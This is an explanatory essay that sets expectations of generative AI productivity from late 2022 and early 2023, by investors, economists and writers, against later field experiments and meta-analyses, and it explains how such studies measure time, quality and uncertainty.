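# Late-2022 expectations of generative AI productivity, checked against field experiments

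## What a workplace AI experiment measures

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in reply to a written request. It became famous through ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. According to History.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), ChatGPT soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. Over the following months, investors, economists and management scholars published estimates of how generative AI would affect office work. Other researchers were measuring such effects directly, by giving an AI tool to some workers and not to others. There are now enough of these experiments to check the early estimates, though the experiments differ a good deal in what they measured, on whom, and with which tool.

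ChatGPT launched as a chat interface to a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI tuned the model towards the replies the trainers preferred. Anyone could use it for free, ask follow-up questions and dispute its answers. OpenAI called the release a research preview and warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that rewording a question slightly could change the reply.

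### The tools, by date

Researchers tested tools from before ChatGPT as well as after it. In the order in which workers used them:

- Autumn 2020 to early 2021: an assistant for customer support, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. It followed each customer's chat and proposed replies that the support agent could send, change or ignore. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, tracked 5,172 agents at a large business-software company, 1,636 of whom received the tool.
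- May and June 2022: GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types and then ran on an OpenAI model called Codex. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server.
- January and February 2023: ChatGPT, still on GPT-3.5. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set writing tasks for 453 professionals, among them marketers, grant writers and managers.
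- 2023: GPT-4, the next OpenAI model, in an experiment with management consultants.
- September 2023 to October 2024: Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms.
- February to June 2025: Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, mostly with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet from the company Anthropic. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested it on 16 programmers and 246 of their own tasks.

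None of these tools is current at the end of 2026, and a result for one of them does not measure its successors. Most of the studies reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-based models, and few tested models from other leading developers.

### The measures

*Productivity* is output of a stated quality per hour worked. In the support study, the output was a solved customer problem, so a chat that ended without a solution did not count. Agents solved 1.97 problems an hour before the tool arrived, and the tool added 0.30, a gain of 15%. Chats became only 8.5% shorter. Most of the remaining gain came from agents handling more chats at the same time, so chat length would have been a poor measure of productivity.

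A *time cut* is the percentage by which a task takes less time with AI. Noy and Zhang's control group needed 27 minutes for a press release, short report or similar piece of writing, and the group with ChatGPT needed 11 minutes less, a cut of about 40%. (That is 67% more output per hour. The two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse.) Becker and colleagues write the same quantity as a formula:

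S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −0.4 means the work took 40% less time with AI, zero means no difference, and a positive value means the work took longer.

An experiment that measured only speed would count a fast, bad memo as a success. A *quality score* is a grade from judges who do not know which pieces of work had AI help. Noy and Zhang paid experienced people from the same occupations to grade each text from 1 to 7, as if they had received it at work. Grades rose by 18%, or 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely grades usually vary. Three judges read every text, and the correlation between their grades was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single grade is therefore an unreliable measure of one memo's quality, but the average over hundreds of memos is much steadier. Programming experiments often use an automatic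 check instead. Peng and colleagues counted the web server as finished once it passed twelve tests, and they state that they did not examine the quality of the code beyond that.

The *average effect* is the mean difference between workers with the tool and those without it, and *heterogeneity* is how much the effect varies among workers. In the support study, the average gain was 15%, but the least skilled fifth of agents gained 36% and the most skilled fifth gained nothing. A manager who expected a 15% gain from every agent would underestimate the gain for the least skilled and overestimate it for the most skilled.

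Every estimate comes from a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. In Peng and colleagues' trial, the programmers who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a 55.8% reduction with an interval from 21% to 89%. The data are therefore compatible with a time saving of anywhere from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The interval is wide partly because only 35 people in each group finished, but large samples can also leave a wide range. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and reports a 26% rise in output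 with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side of that estimate gives a range of roughly 6% to 46%.

### Why chance should decide who gets the tool

Suppose an office gives AI licences to the first ten people who ask. These keen workers already answered twelve routine emails an hour, while their colleagues answered eight. A month later neither rate has changed, but the manager compares the two groups and credits the software with a 50% gain. If a coin toss had determined who got a licence, both groups would have had similar numbers of fast and slow workers, and any later gap could reasonably be attributed to the software. Randomised controlled trials work this way, and *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, treats them as grounds for high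 confidence about cause.

The customer support study had a milder version of the problem in the office example, because managers chose who trained on the assistant and when. Agents who eventually received it solved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never did solved 1.7 in both periods. Comparing only the later rates would have made the assistant's effect look like a gain of nearly 50%.

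Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's output with that agent's earlier record, and used agents without the tool to estimate how output would have changed anyway, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimated gain was 24% after adjusting only for date and location, and 15% after also adjusting for differences between individual agents and time in the job. Unlike random assignment, this method assumes that both groups' output would have followed parallel paths if nobody had received the tool. The company also ran a pilot in August 2020 that randomised about 50 workers, and its gains were of similar size, which offers some reassurance. However, the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they had to compare 22 treated agents with all colleagues who did not yet have the tool.

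### Four ways to run the comparison

The cleanest measurements come from online experiments with set tasks. Researchers recruit strangers through a website, give everyone the same kind of assignment and let chance decide who may use AI. They can control details that an employer never could. Noy and Zhang had the control group sign up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups lost similar time to registration, and they made a fifth of participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task to see whether quality rose at equal effort. (It did, by 0.33 standard deviations, though in this smaller group the rise was not statistically significant.)

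A workplace AI experiment measures the effect of AI on the task tested, under the incentives offered. Noy and Zhang's writing assignments took 20 to 30 minutes, fitted into a short prompt, and required neither knowledge of a particular company nor precise facts. They guessed that direct gains in the real economy would be somewhat lower. Peng and colleagues paid participants between $20 and $160 depending on speed. Becker and colleagues object that the task, a basic web server, resembles much of the code such models train on, which may overstate the AI's benefit.

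A second design keeps the set task but recruits a firm's own staff, which removes the worry that participants are less skilled than people who do the job for a living. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, programmers were about 21% faster with AI after adjustment for other factors. The study of consultants using GPT-4 also had this design. Because researchers choose the tasks, they can include one they expect the model to fail at and compare AI's effect on tasks within and beyond its abilities. This control is also the design's weakness, because the experiment doesn't measure how often each kind of task comes up in an ordinary week.

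A workplace experiment introduces the tool into daily work. Researchers can choose at random which workers get it, as at Microsoft's 66 partner firms. Alternatively, groups can get the tool at different dates, so that researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting, as in the support study. This second design, a staggered rollout, counts as random assignment only if the order is random. In both designs, workers decide when to use the tool, and many hardly use it. Workers with a licence in the Microsoft study used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average.

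Weekly time on email fell by an average of 1.3 hours across everyone who received a licence, which is the figure an employer needs to predict the effect of a batch of licences. Dillon and colleagues estimate a fall of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who became regular users because of the licence, meaning they used the tool in at least half of the weeks. In effect, they divide the average fall by the rise in the share of regular users, which assumes that a licence helps only through regular use. The two figures imply that the licences turned a little over a third of recipients into regular users. If occasional users also saved some time, 3.6 hours is too high.

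Daily work is hard to measure. Microsoft's logs recorded hours spent in email and the time from a document's creation to its completion, but not what anyone wrote, so they don't measure quality. Counts of output can mislead, because a programmer with an AI tool may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by timing how long programmers took to finish tasks defined in advance. Each programmer listed real tasks on a project they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

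A field study can detect effects that no set task would contain. At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an AI support assistant worked mainly in the first stage of each chat, where agents identify the problem and propose a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents also moved faster in the later stages and that customers had to contribute less to the conversation.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, and they think the difference reflects the difficulty of fitting the tools into real work. The choice of tasks probably also contributes, since more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined ones.

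Surveys of self-reported time savings have the widest scope, because they can cover every occupation and tool. Merola and colleagues collect three, in which users in Denmark, South Korea and the United States put their savings at about 3%, 3.8% and 5.4% of working time. These savings are much smaller than a 40% time cut on a press release, partly because they are shares of the whole working week and not of one task. But a survey has no comparison group, and it depends on people knowing how long the work would have taken without AI, which they estimate poorly. Peng's freelancers guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, when the measured time cut was 55.8%. The programmers who used Cursor believed afterwards that AI had shortened their work by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%.

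## What people expected between September 2022 and April 2023

People who forecast in late 2022 how generative AI would affect office work usually had even less evidence than the programmers who misjudged Cursor. Several had used ChatGPT for a week or two, and some wrote before it existed.

From September to December 2022, forecasters could draw on what was known about GPT-3, GitHub Copilot, image generators such as Midjourney and, from 30 November, the first version of ChatGPT. From January to April 2023, they could also draw on months of public use and, from March, GPT-4. Forecasting was easier in April than in December, so the two periods need separate treatment.

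### An investor's 10%

The clearest early estimate came from *Generative AI*, an essay the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published on 19 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. The firm wrote that the technology can make billions of knowledge and creative workers "at least 10% more efficient and/or creative", and so could create trillions of dollars of value.

Sequoia gave no calculation for either figure. The trillions follow from the 10% by multiplication. For example, if a billion workers each produced $20,000 of output a year, 10% more would be worth $2 trillion. Sequoia gave no source for the 10%, no date by which it should come true and no upper limit. The wording "and/or creative" also makes the claim hard to refute, since a worker could satisfy it by becoming more creative without finishing anything sooner.

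The closest Sequoia's essay came to a measurement was crediting GitHub Copilot with nearly 40% of the code in projects where programmers had installed it. That figure doesn't show how much time programmers saved. If a programmer spends two hours of an eight-hour day typing code and Copilot types 40% of it instantly, the programmer saves 48 minutes, or 10% of the day, and less if they have to read and correct the suggestions. Researchers had run a timed trial of Copilot with freelancers that May and June, but Sequoia did not cite it.

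Sequoia thought the models of the day were good enough for first drafts of blog posts and prototypes of logos, and expected the drafts to improve until people could use them as finished work. It also published a chart of future abilities, and called its dates from 2025 onwards a guess. According to The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022), the chart showed AI largely replacing or complementing human labour in code, language and images by 2030.

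The firm had an obvious interest in optimism about the size of the market, because such optimism helps to attract founders. It had already invested in generative AI companies, and the essay closed by inviting founders to email the firm. Even so, a 10% gain looks modest compared with some later claims.

### Drafts for a person to edit

Most of the 2022 forecasters expected a person to give instructions, the AI to produce a draft, and the person to correct it. The fullest account is *Generative AI: autocomplete for everything*, a blog post from around the start of December by Noah Smith, who writes about economics, and roon, a pseudonymous researcher at an AI company. The post does not mention ChatGPT. Smith and roon called this method the "sandwich" because human work comes before and after the machine's. They expected lawyers to write briefs this way, marketers to write campaigns, and consultants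 to turn a short idea into a whole slide deck.

Smith and roon expected generative AI to take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest to people, as past machines had, because its strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Copilot can recall the details of thousands of programming tools, which no engineer can, but the engineer understands what the business needs. Midjourney can compose a striking picture but may draw a hand with six fingers. They therefore expected a person and an AI working together to outperform either alone, and cited a result from Anthropic in which people working with an AI assistant did so.

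They also argued that people would keep jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. This relied on *comparative advantage*, the principle that it is best to specialise in whatever you give up least to do. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of his time is worth more on deals than on letters. Computing power is also limited, so AI firms would put it to its most valuable uses and leave other work to people. This argument is about jobs and gives no reason to expect any particular gain in output per hour, and the post has no figure for one. The post forecast that AI "gives humans superpowers", after a long and difficult adjustment.

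A software developer wrote in an undated reply on Noahpinion, Smith's blog, that Copilot could help with only a "vanishingly small" part of his time. He explained that changing one line in a large system often means reading hundreds of others to see what the change might break, which Copilot could not do for him. He expected "an incremental bump, no more". Another reader, at a content marketing company, thought in a reply that was also undated that writers who repaired AI drafts would work longer hours.

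The technology reporter Timothy Lee described nearly the same workflow for journalism in *I can't stop thinking about the implications of ChatGPT*, an essay published in Full Stack Economics in about mid-December. He thought that in ten years a reporter might write a list of facts, ask an AI for five or ten candidate articles, note what to change and run the request again. He estimated that 20 or 30% of his articles for Ars Technica had done little more than summarise public documents. Many of these were short, so they presumably took up a smaller share of his working hours.

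Lee expected a reporter to skim the finished article for mistakes, and Smith and roon expected a writer to adjust some phrasing and add links. Both forecasts of higher productivity depend on editing taking much less time than writing, but neither text includes a measurement of the difference.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, described one student's time savings in a December 2022 article for Harvard Business Review. According to NYSSCPA's *New Chatbot Could Mean Sweeping Changes for the World of Work*, a summary for accountants in New York, the student finished a four-hour project in less than an hour after Mollick introduced them to ChatGPT.

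Taken literally, that is a time cut of more than 75%, or over four times as much output per hour. But this is a single case with no comparison group, so the four hours are a guess, and the summary contains no grade for the result. A professor is also more likely to repeat the story of a student who saved three hours than of one who saved ten minutes. From this story alone, a reader could conclude little more than that ChatGPT sometimes saves a lot of time.

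Mollick had been more systematic in the week after the launch, when he tried ChatGPT on his own duties one at a time for *The Mechanical Professor*. It wrote an adequate syllabus, a good standard assignment and working code for a statistics program. It could grade to a set of criteria, though less consistently than he wanted. It was poor at academic writing, could not do original research and refused to provide citations. He judged it worse than a human professor at every task, but still expected it to change the world sooner and more drastically than people thought.

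The exercise shows much more clearly than the story about the student where the tool was strong, but it does not measure the time a person would need. Mollick noted that ChatGPT produced two opinion articles in less than a second each. He called them decent starting points but did not say how long he would have needed to make them publishable. He also wrote a newsletter about such experiments, and he may have favored surprising results because they make better reading.

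Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate in economics, let ChatGPT write one paragraph of his New York Times column *Does ChatGPT Mean Robots Are Coming For Skilled Jobs?*, published the week after the launch, and told readers only afterwards. He thought the paragraph was arguably better than many people would have managed. It was a bland summary of how AI might affect knowledge workers, the sort of text the early model wrote best.

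### Errors and the cost of checking

On 6 December 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech intended to persuade without regard for truth. They argued that a language model learns to produce plausible text, so its wrong answers sound as convincing as its right ones, and a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart.

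They concluded that the tool would be useful for only some tasks. These included work where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program; fiction, which need not be true; and translation, because the model can learn correct translations from the many web pages that exist in several languages. For many other purposes, they wrote, even a 10% failure rate is too high.

A simple sum makes the role of checking clearer. Let *h* be the time a task takes by hand, *p* the time to write the request, *c* the time to check the draft, and *f* the share of drafts so bad that the worker starts again. The average time with AI is then:

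t = p + c + f × h

If a memo takes 60 minutes to write by hand, 5 minutes to request from the tool and 10 to check, and one draft in ten must be rewritten by hand, the average time is 5 + 10 + 6 = 21 minutes, a cut of 65%. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 61 minutes and the tool saves no time. Whether a 10% failure rate is tolerable therefore depends on how easy the errors are to spot. These figures also hold only if the worker catches every bad draft, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubted for questions about health or science.

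They applied the same reasoning to programming. They thought ChatGPT was promising for finding bugs, but that it was unclear whether checking generated code would be faster than writing it. They also cited a study in which Copilot produced insecure code 40% of the time, and noted that the study didn't compare it with human programmers. At Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, users posted thousands of wrong answers from ChatGPT, and the site banned such answers within a week. Using ChatGPT had saved the posters time, but experts had to spend time vetting the answers.

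Lee reported that ChatGPT gave him driving directions to an airport with left and right turns reversed. It also gave him a "prime" number that was divisible by three, even though it could write a correct program for testing whether a number is prime. He compared ChatGPT with self-driving cars, which learned to handle 99% of trips fairly quickly but then had to match human drivers, who have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. He wrote that nobody would want a tax program that was wrong 5% of the time, so people would still have to check the answers for some years.

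Narayanan and Kapoor, open critics of AI hype, underestimated demand. They found it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in their everyday lives, but ChatGPT passed 100 million users in its first two months, according to Korinek's *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (2023). Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about errors does not depend on that forecast.

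### Winners and losers, as seen in December 2022

Krugman's column was mainly about which workers would lose out. He wrote that American workers had become almost five times as productive since the early postwar years without any long-term rise in unemployment, but that particular trades had suffered badly. Half a million Americans mined coal in 1948, and most of those jobs were gone by the early 21st century. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual labour, while demand for educated workers grew. ChatGPT might reverse that pattern. Krugman expected society to become richer in the long run, but warned that some people with expensive educations might earn much less than they had planned on, or be out of work. He did not estimate how many people would be affected, or when.

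Lee expected that generative AI would, at least at first, probably raise the productivity of the most knowledgeable and talented people in creative industries, who would take a larger share of the work and leave their less talented colleagues with worse prospects. He thought it was far too early to say what would happen after that. Noah and roon leaned towards a different view, at least for programming. They thought Copilot would help people write unfamiliar programs with little experience, and would create more programmers. None of them estimated the size of these effects.

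Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Smith and roon on 16 December in *Generative AI: My Enhancement, Your Replacement* (2022). As the title suggests, a tool that makes one worker more productive can replace another, and an average can hide this. If one illustrator with an AI tool can do the work of three, her productivity has tripled, but two other illustrators may have no work. A study of her alone would record a large gain and miss their loss.

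### Early 2023: ratings and more demonstrations

The most detailed task list came in February 2023 from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. He tried 25 research tasks, mostly on a GPT-3 model slightly more powerful than ChatGPT, and rated each from 1 to 3 as of 1 February. A 3 meant that the tool would definitely save time, a 2 that it probably would under careful oversight, and a 1 that results were too inconsistent to trust. Thirteen tasks got a 3, including all five writing tasks. Nine got a 2, including writing and debugging code. Only searching the literature, deriving equations and explaining mathematical models got a 1.

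Korinek showed some of the failures in full. When asked to solve a textbook problem about a consumer's choices, the model set it up correctly, made a mistake in one derivative and then wrote what he called gibberish. It completed the solution after he corrected the mistake. In a short program, it found three typing errors but missed a number that made no sense. He still found the tool worthwhile for "micro tasks", jobs too small to hand to a human assistant, because an instant answer with occasional errors was better than waiting for a person.

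These are one economist's opinions, based on his own use, and he said they were subjective. He reported funding from the Brookings Institution, a research institute, and Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He predicted that economists who used language models would become "significantly more productive", but gave no percentage. A reader could still check his list task by task, unlike the claim about "superpowers".

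Fortune (2023) reported another demonstration in March, in which Mollick gave himself half an hour to market a business game from Wharton's teaching unit. Microsoft's Bing, which by then ran on GPT-4, wrote four promotional emails totalling 1,757 words in under three minutes. The word count is not evidence that the emails would have sold the game.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, worried more about pay. Fortune (2023) reported in February that he compared ChatGPT with Uber, which did not reduce demand for taxi drivers but cut their wages by about 10% by increasing competition. The 10% applies to drivers, so the comparison was more an analogy than a forecast for office workers. Still, it suggests that weaker workers would gain ground, because a tool that lets more people do a job acceptably increases competition.

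### Goldman Sachs's growth estimate

On 26 March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that widespread adoption of generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, about double the recent rate of 1.5% a year. After a decade, output per hour would be about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been.

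The economists reached the figure in four steps:

- They used a US government database of occupations to judge which tasks AI could do, and put the total at about a quarter of all work.
- They sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could take over. Where it was at least half, they assumed that AI would replace the worker, which came to 7% of employment. Another 63% of workers would keep their jobs and use AI for part of them. The remaining 30% would notice little.
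- For workers who kept their jobs, they assumed gains in line with earlier studies of firms that had adopted AI, typically 2 to 3 points of extra productivity growth a year.
- They assumed that most replaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

Most of the estimate depends on productivity gains among workers who keep their jobs. In a scenario where AI replaces nobody, the boost is still 1.2 points. But the studies behind those gains looked at older kinds of AI, and the economists warned that extrapolating from them was hard. Firms that adopt a new technology early may also have been improving faster anyway.

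Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. Over ten years, that would raise output per hour by between 3% and about a third. The boost would be 0.3 points a year if AI could only manage simple tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it could analyse the cost of medical care across all American hospitals. Spreading the same gains over 20 years would halve the yearly boost. The range comes from what-if calculations with no probabilities attached, so it is not a confidence interval.

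They also estimated a 7% rise in annual global GDP, or almost $7 trillion. Because the technology's abilities and adoption were so uncertain, they left all of this out of the bank's baseline forecasts. Newspaper readers were less likely to see this caution. For example, Fortune's *ChatGPT could finally turn workers' 4-day week dream into reality* (2023) repeated the 7%, and the estimate that AI could affect 300 million jobs, without the range.

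Goldman Sachs writes such reports for investors, and it discloses that its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. It also forbids analysts to own shares in companies they cover. The report's method shows no obvious sign of influence from the bank's financial interests, and the report explains it openly enough for others to change the assumptions.

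### How soon

The 1.5-point forecast had no start date, because its ten years would begin when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues pointed out that productivity booms after the electric motor and the personal computer had taken about 20 years to begin. The same delay from 2022 would put the boom in the early 2040s, though they thought ChatGPT's ease of use could shorten it. In a later Goldman Sachs forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and Kodnani, who had co-written the March report, expected a measurable effect from 2027 and a 0.4-percentage-point boost to annual American growth by 2034.

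Krugman relied on the same history in a column of 31 March 2023, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023). Electric motors became widely available in the 1890s, but factories still had several cramped storeys, because a single steam engine in the basement had driven every machine through shafts and pulleys. Owners took decades to work out that machines with their own motors could be spread across a long, single-storey building with wide aisles, and the large productivity gains came only after the First World War. The gains from computers were also delayed. Taylor (2023), in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*, quotes Krugman's observation that American productivity growth was slow for at least two decades after computing power began to rise steeply.

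Krugman concluded that ChatGPT and its successors were "probably an economic story for the 2030s, not for the next few years". He also wrote, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Paul Krugman on AI* (2023), that language models in their current form should not change growth projections for the next year, and probably not by much for the next decade. His forecast is compatible with Goldman Sachs's, since a boom that begins only after half of businesses adopt the technology could easily come in the 2030s, but newspapers presented him as the sceptic and Goldman Sachs as the enthusiast. In *Technology and Social Change* (June 2026), Krugman still considered AI's economic impact unclear.

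Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate at the London School of Economics who studies automation and work, was more hopeful. In an early April 2023 interview, according to Fortune, he said, "We could move to a four-day week easily." He cited no study. He also said that firms would adopt the technology slowly and that a real impact would take a long time.

His remark still implies a 25% gain in output per hour, because doing five days' work in four takes 20% less time. Prakash (2023), in *Nobel Prize-winning economist who said ChatGPT would result in a four-day workweek*, reports that he put it in those terms himself that December, for "many professions". The gain might not lead to a day off, because employers and workers could instead take it as more output or higher pay.

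### Few numbers, one range and no losses

| Date | Forecaster | Size of gain | Range | Named weak spots or losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | Sequoia Capital | at least 10% | none | none |
| About 1 Dec 2022 | Noah and roon | none | none | "some people", unspecified |
| Dec 2022 | *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* | none | none | health, search, education; perhaps writing code |
| Dec 2022 | Krugman | none | none | people with expensive educations |
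| Dec 2022 | Mollick | one project, 4 hours to under 1 | none | original research, citations |
| Dec 2022 | Full Stack Economics | none | none | directions, arithmetic; less talented creative workers |
| Feb 2023 | Korinek | none | none | literature search, mathematics |
| March 2023 | Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 points a year | 0.3 to 3.0 | the 7% of workers AI would replace |
| April 2023 | Pissarides | 25% (implied) | none | none |

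The four estimates of the gain measure different things: a worker's efficiency or creativity, one student's work in an afternoon, a country's growth rate and the length of the working week. Only Goldman Sachs gave a range, and even its lowest scenario was a gain. None of the four included the possibility that AI would slow people down, as it did some programmers who used Cursor in 2025.

Nearly all the weak spots in the table are tasks that the AI did badly by itself. A person may still do no worse on these tasks with AI than without it. If a worker knows that ChatGPT invents citations, she can look them up herself and lose nothing. She does worse only if she trusts a bad answer or spends longer repairing a draft than she would have spent writing it. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to predicting such losses, with their doubts about generated code and answers that nobody can check. Korinek's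 scale had no rating for such losses, since its lowest rating meant only that a use was experimental.

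## Turning the expectations into claims that can be tested

Most of these early statements are too loose to test. In December 2022, for example, Mollick told a columnist that ChatGPT was "transformative for productivity" for white-collar workers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2022). It is hard to say what measured gain would have proved him wrong. To compare such expectations with experiments, we need to give each one a threshold that a result could miss. The threshold should come from the original wording as far as possible, because choosing it from the results would make nearly every forecast correct.

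### Converting time into output

Some forecasts are about time and others about output, so comparing them takes a conversion. If a task takes a fraction *s* less time, the ratio of new to old output per hour is:

R = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

A 40% time cut gives 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times the output per hour, or 67% more. Conversely, 15% more output per hour means a time cut of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.15, or 13%. If the work takes 19% longer, *s* is negative and output per hour is 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times what it was, or 16% less.

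| Time per task | Output ratio | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 75% less | 4.00 | +300% |
| 55.8% less | 2.26 | +126% |
| 50% less | 2.00 | +100% |
| 40% less | 1.67 | +67% |
| 13% less | 1.15 | +15% |
| 9% less | 1.10 | +10% |
| 19% more | 0.84 | −16% |

The percentage cut in time and the percentage gain in output per hour are close for small changes and far apart for large ones. Peng and colleagues described their 55.8% time cut with Copilot as a 55.8% increase in productivity, but the increase was 126%. The freelancers' guess of 35% was therefore much further off than it appears in the paper. Converting also widens the uncertainty, since a time cut of 21% to 89% means anywhere from 27% more output per hour to nine times as much.

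Reviews that pool many experiments often use a third unit, Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can combine minutes, grades and error rates. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers and found a *g* of 0.33 in favour of AI. The equivalent saving in minutes depends on how much completion times vary. If a task takes 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 30, the saving is about 10 minutes, or 17%. If the standard deviation is 6, the saving is about 2 minutes, or 3%. A pooled *g* can therefore show that a tool helps without showing whether the gain reaches 10%.

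### Five claims

The early statements reduce to five claims. In the table, "interval" means the 95% confidence interval.

| Claim | Confirmed if | Refuted if | Undecided if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge workers gain at least 10% | The whole interval for output per hour is above 10% in most occupations tested, at no loss of quality | The whole interval is below 10% in most of them | Intervals include 10%, or occupations disagree |
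| 2. Drafting and coding take between half and a quarter of the time | The whole interval for the time cut is above 50% | The whole interval is below 50% | The interval includes 50% |
| 3. AI drafts, a person edits, and the pair beats either alone | The pair's work is better than that of the stronger of the two | The pair's work is worse than that of the stronger | Nobody tested the AI alone, or the gap could be chance |
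| 4a. Everyone gains, including novices doing unfamiliar work | The weakest and the strongest workers both gain | Either group gains nothing or loses | The groups are too small to tell |
| 4b. Mainly the less expert gain, and costly expertise loses value | Weaker workers gain more, and experts' relative pay falls | The strongest gain as much or more, or experts' relative pay holds up | The gap in output narrows, but nobody has measured pay |
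| 5a. Large economy-wide gains come soon | AI adds at least 1 percentage point a year to national productivity growth before 2030 | 2030 arrives without such a rise | It is not yet 2030, or the rise may have another cause |
| 5b. They do not come before the 2030s | 2030 arrives without such a rise | Such a rise comes earlier | As for 5a |

The 10% figure comes from Sequoia Capital. The version in the table omits the firm's alternative of greater creativity and its "can", which asserts only a possibility. Testing this version also requires a precise estimate. The 26% gain among programmers at three large companies would not settle it, because the range of roughly 6% to 46% includes values below 10%.

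"More efficient" also doesn't specify which tasks to count. METR (2026), the research group behind the Cursor trial, gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four changes to a program. AI halves the time she needs for each program change but doesn't speed up the documents. If she keeps dividing her day equally, she finishes four documents and eight changes.

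Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. METR argues that the gain in the value of her work lies between the two, as long as she divides her time sensibly. So the claim holds if the gain on the old tasks is above 10%, and fails if the gain on the new tasks is below 10%. When people misjudge where AI helps them, as the Cursor programmers did, the order of the two gains can reverse and this test no longer works.

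The claim that drafting and coding would take half to a quarter of the time generalises from two cases, and nobody quite stated it that broadly. The "half" comes from GitHub's *Research* (2022), a company post of 7 September that announced the result of the Copilot trial, and the "quarter" from Mollick's student with the four-hour project. Because the claim is partly based on the Copilot trial, that trial cannot also confirm it. A test needs other workers and other tasks, and must measure the time until the work is finished, including writing requests and correcting drafts. A 40% time cut would be a big gain but would still fall short of this claim.

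Smith and roon expected people and AI to do better together than either would alone. Testing that requires comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Suppose a person's reports score 60, the AI's 80 and the pair's 75. The AI has helped the person, but the person's editing has made the AI's reports worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls this *augmentation*, because the pair beats the person, and uses *synergy* for a pair that beats both. The comparison has to be about quality, because a pair will nearly always be slower than an AI that writes an article in a second.

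Most experiments have no group in which AI works alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 included such a group. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in those 171 comparisons they fell 0.35 short of people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Their 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23.

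These averages are evidence against the claim as a general rule, but it may still hold for some kinds of work. The results varied widely, and pairs did better where the person and the AI divided the work, which is roughly what Smith and roon had in mind. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because taking the better of two uncertain averages tends to pick one that chance improved. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

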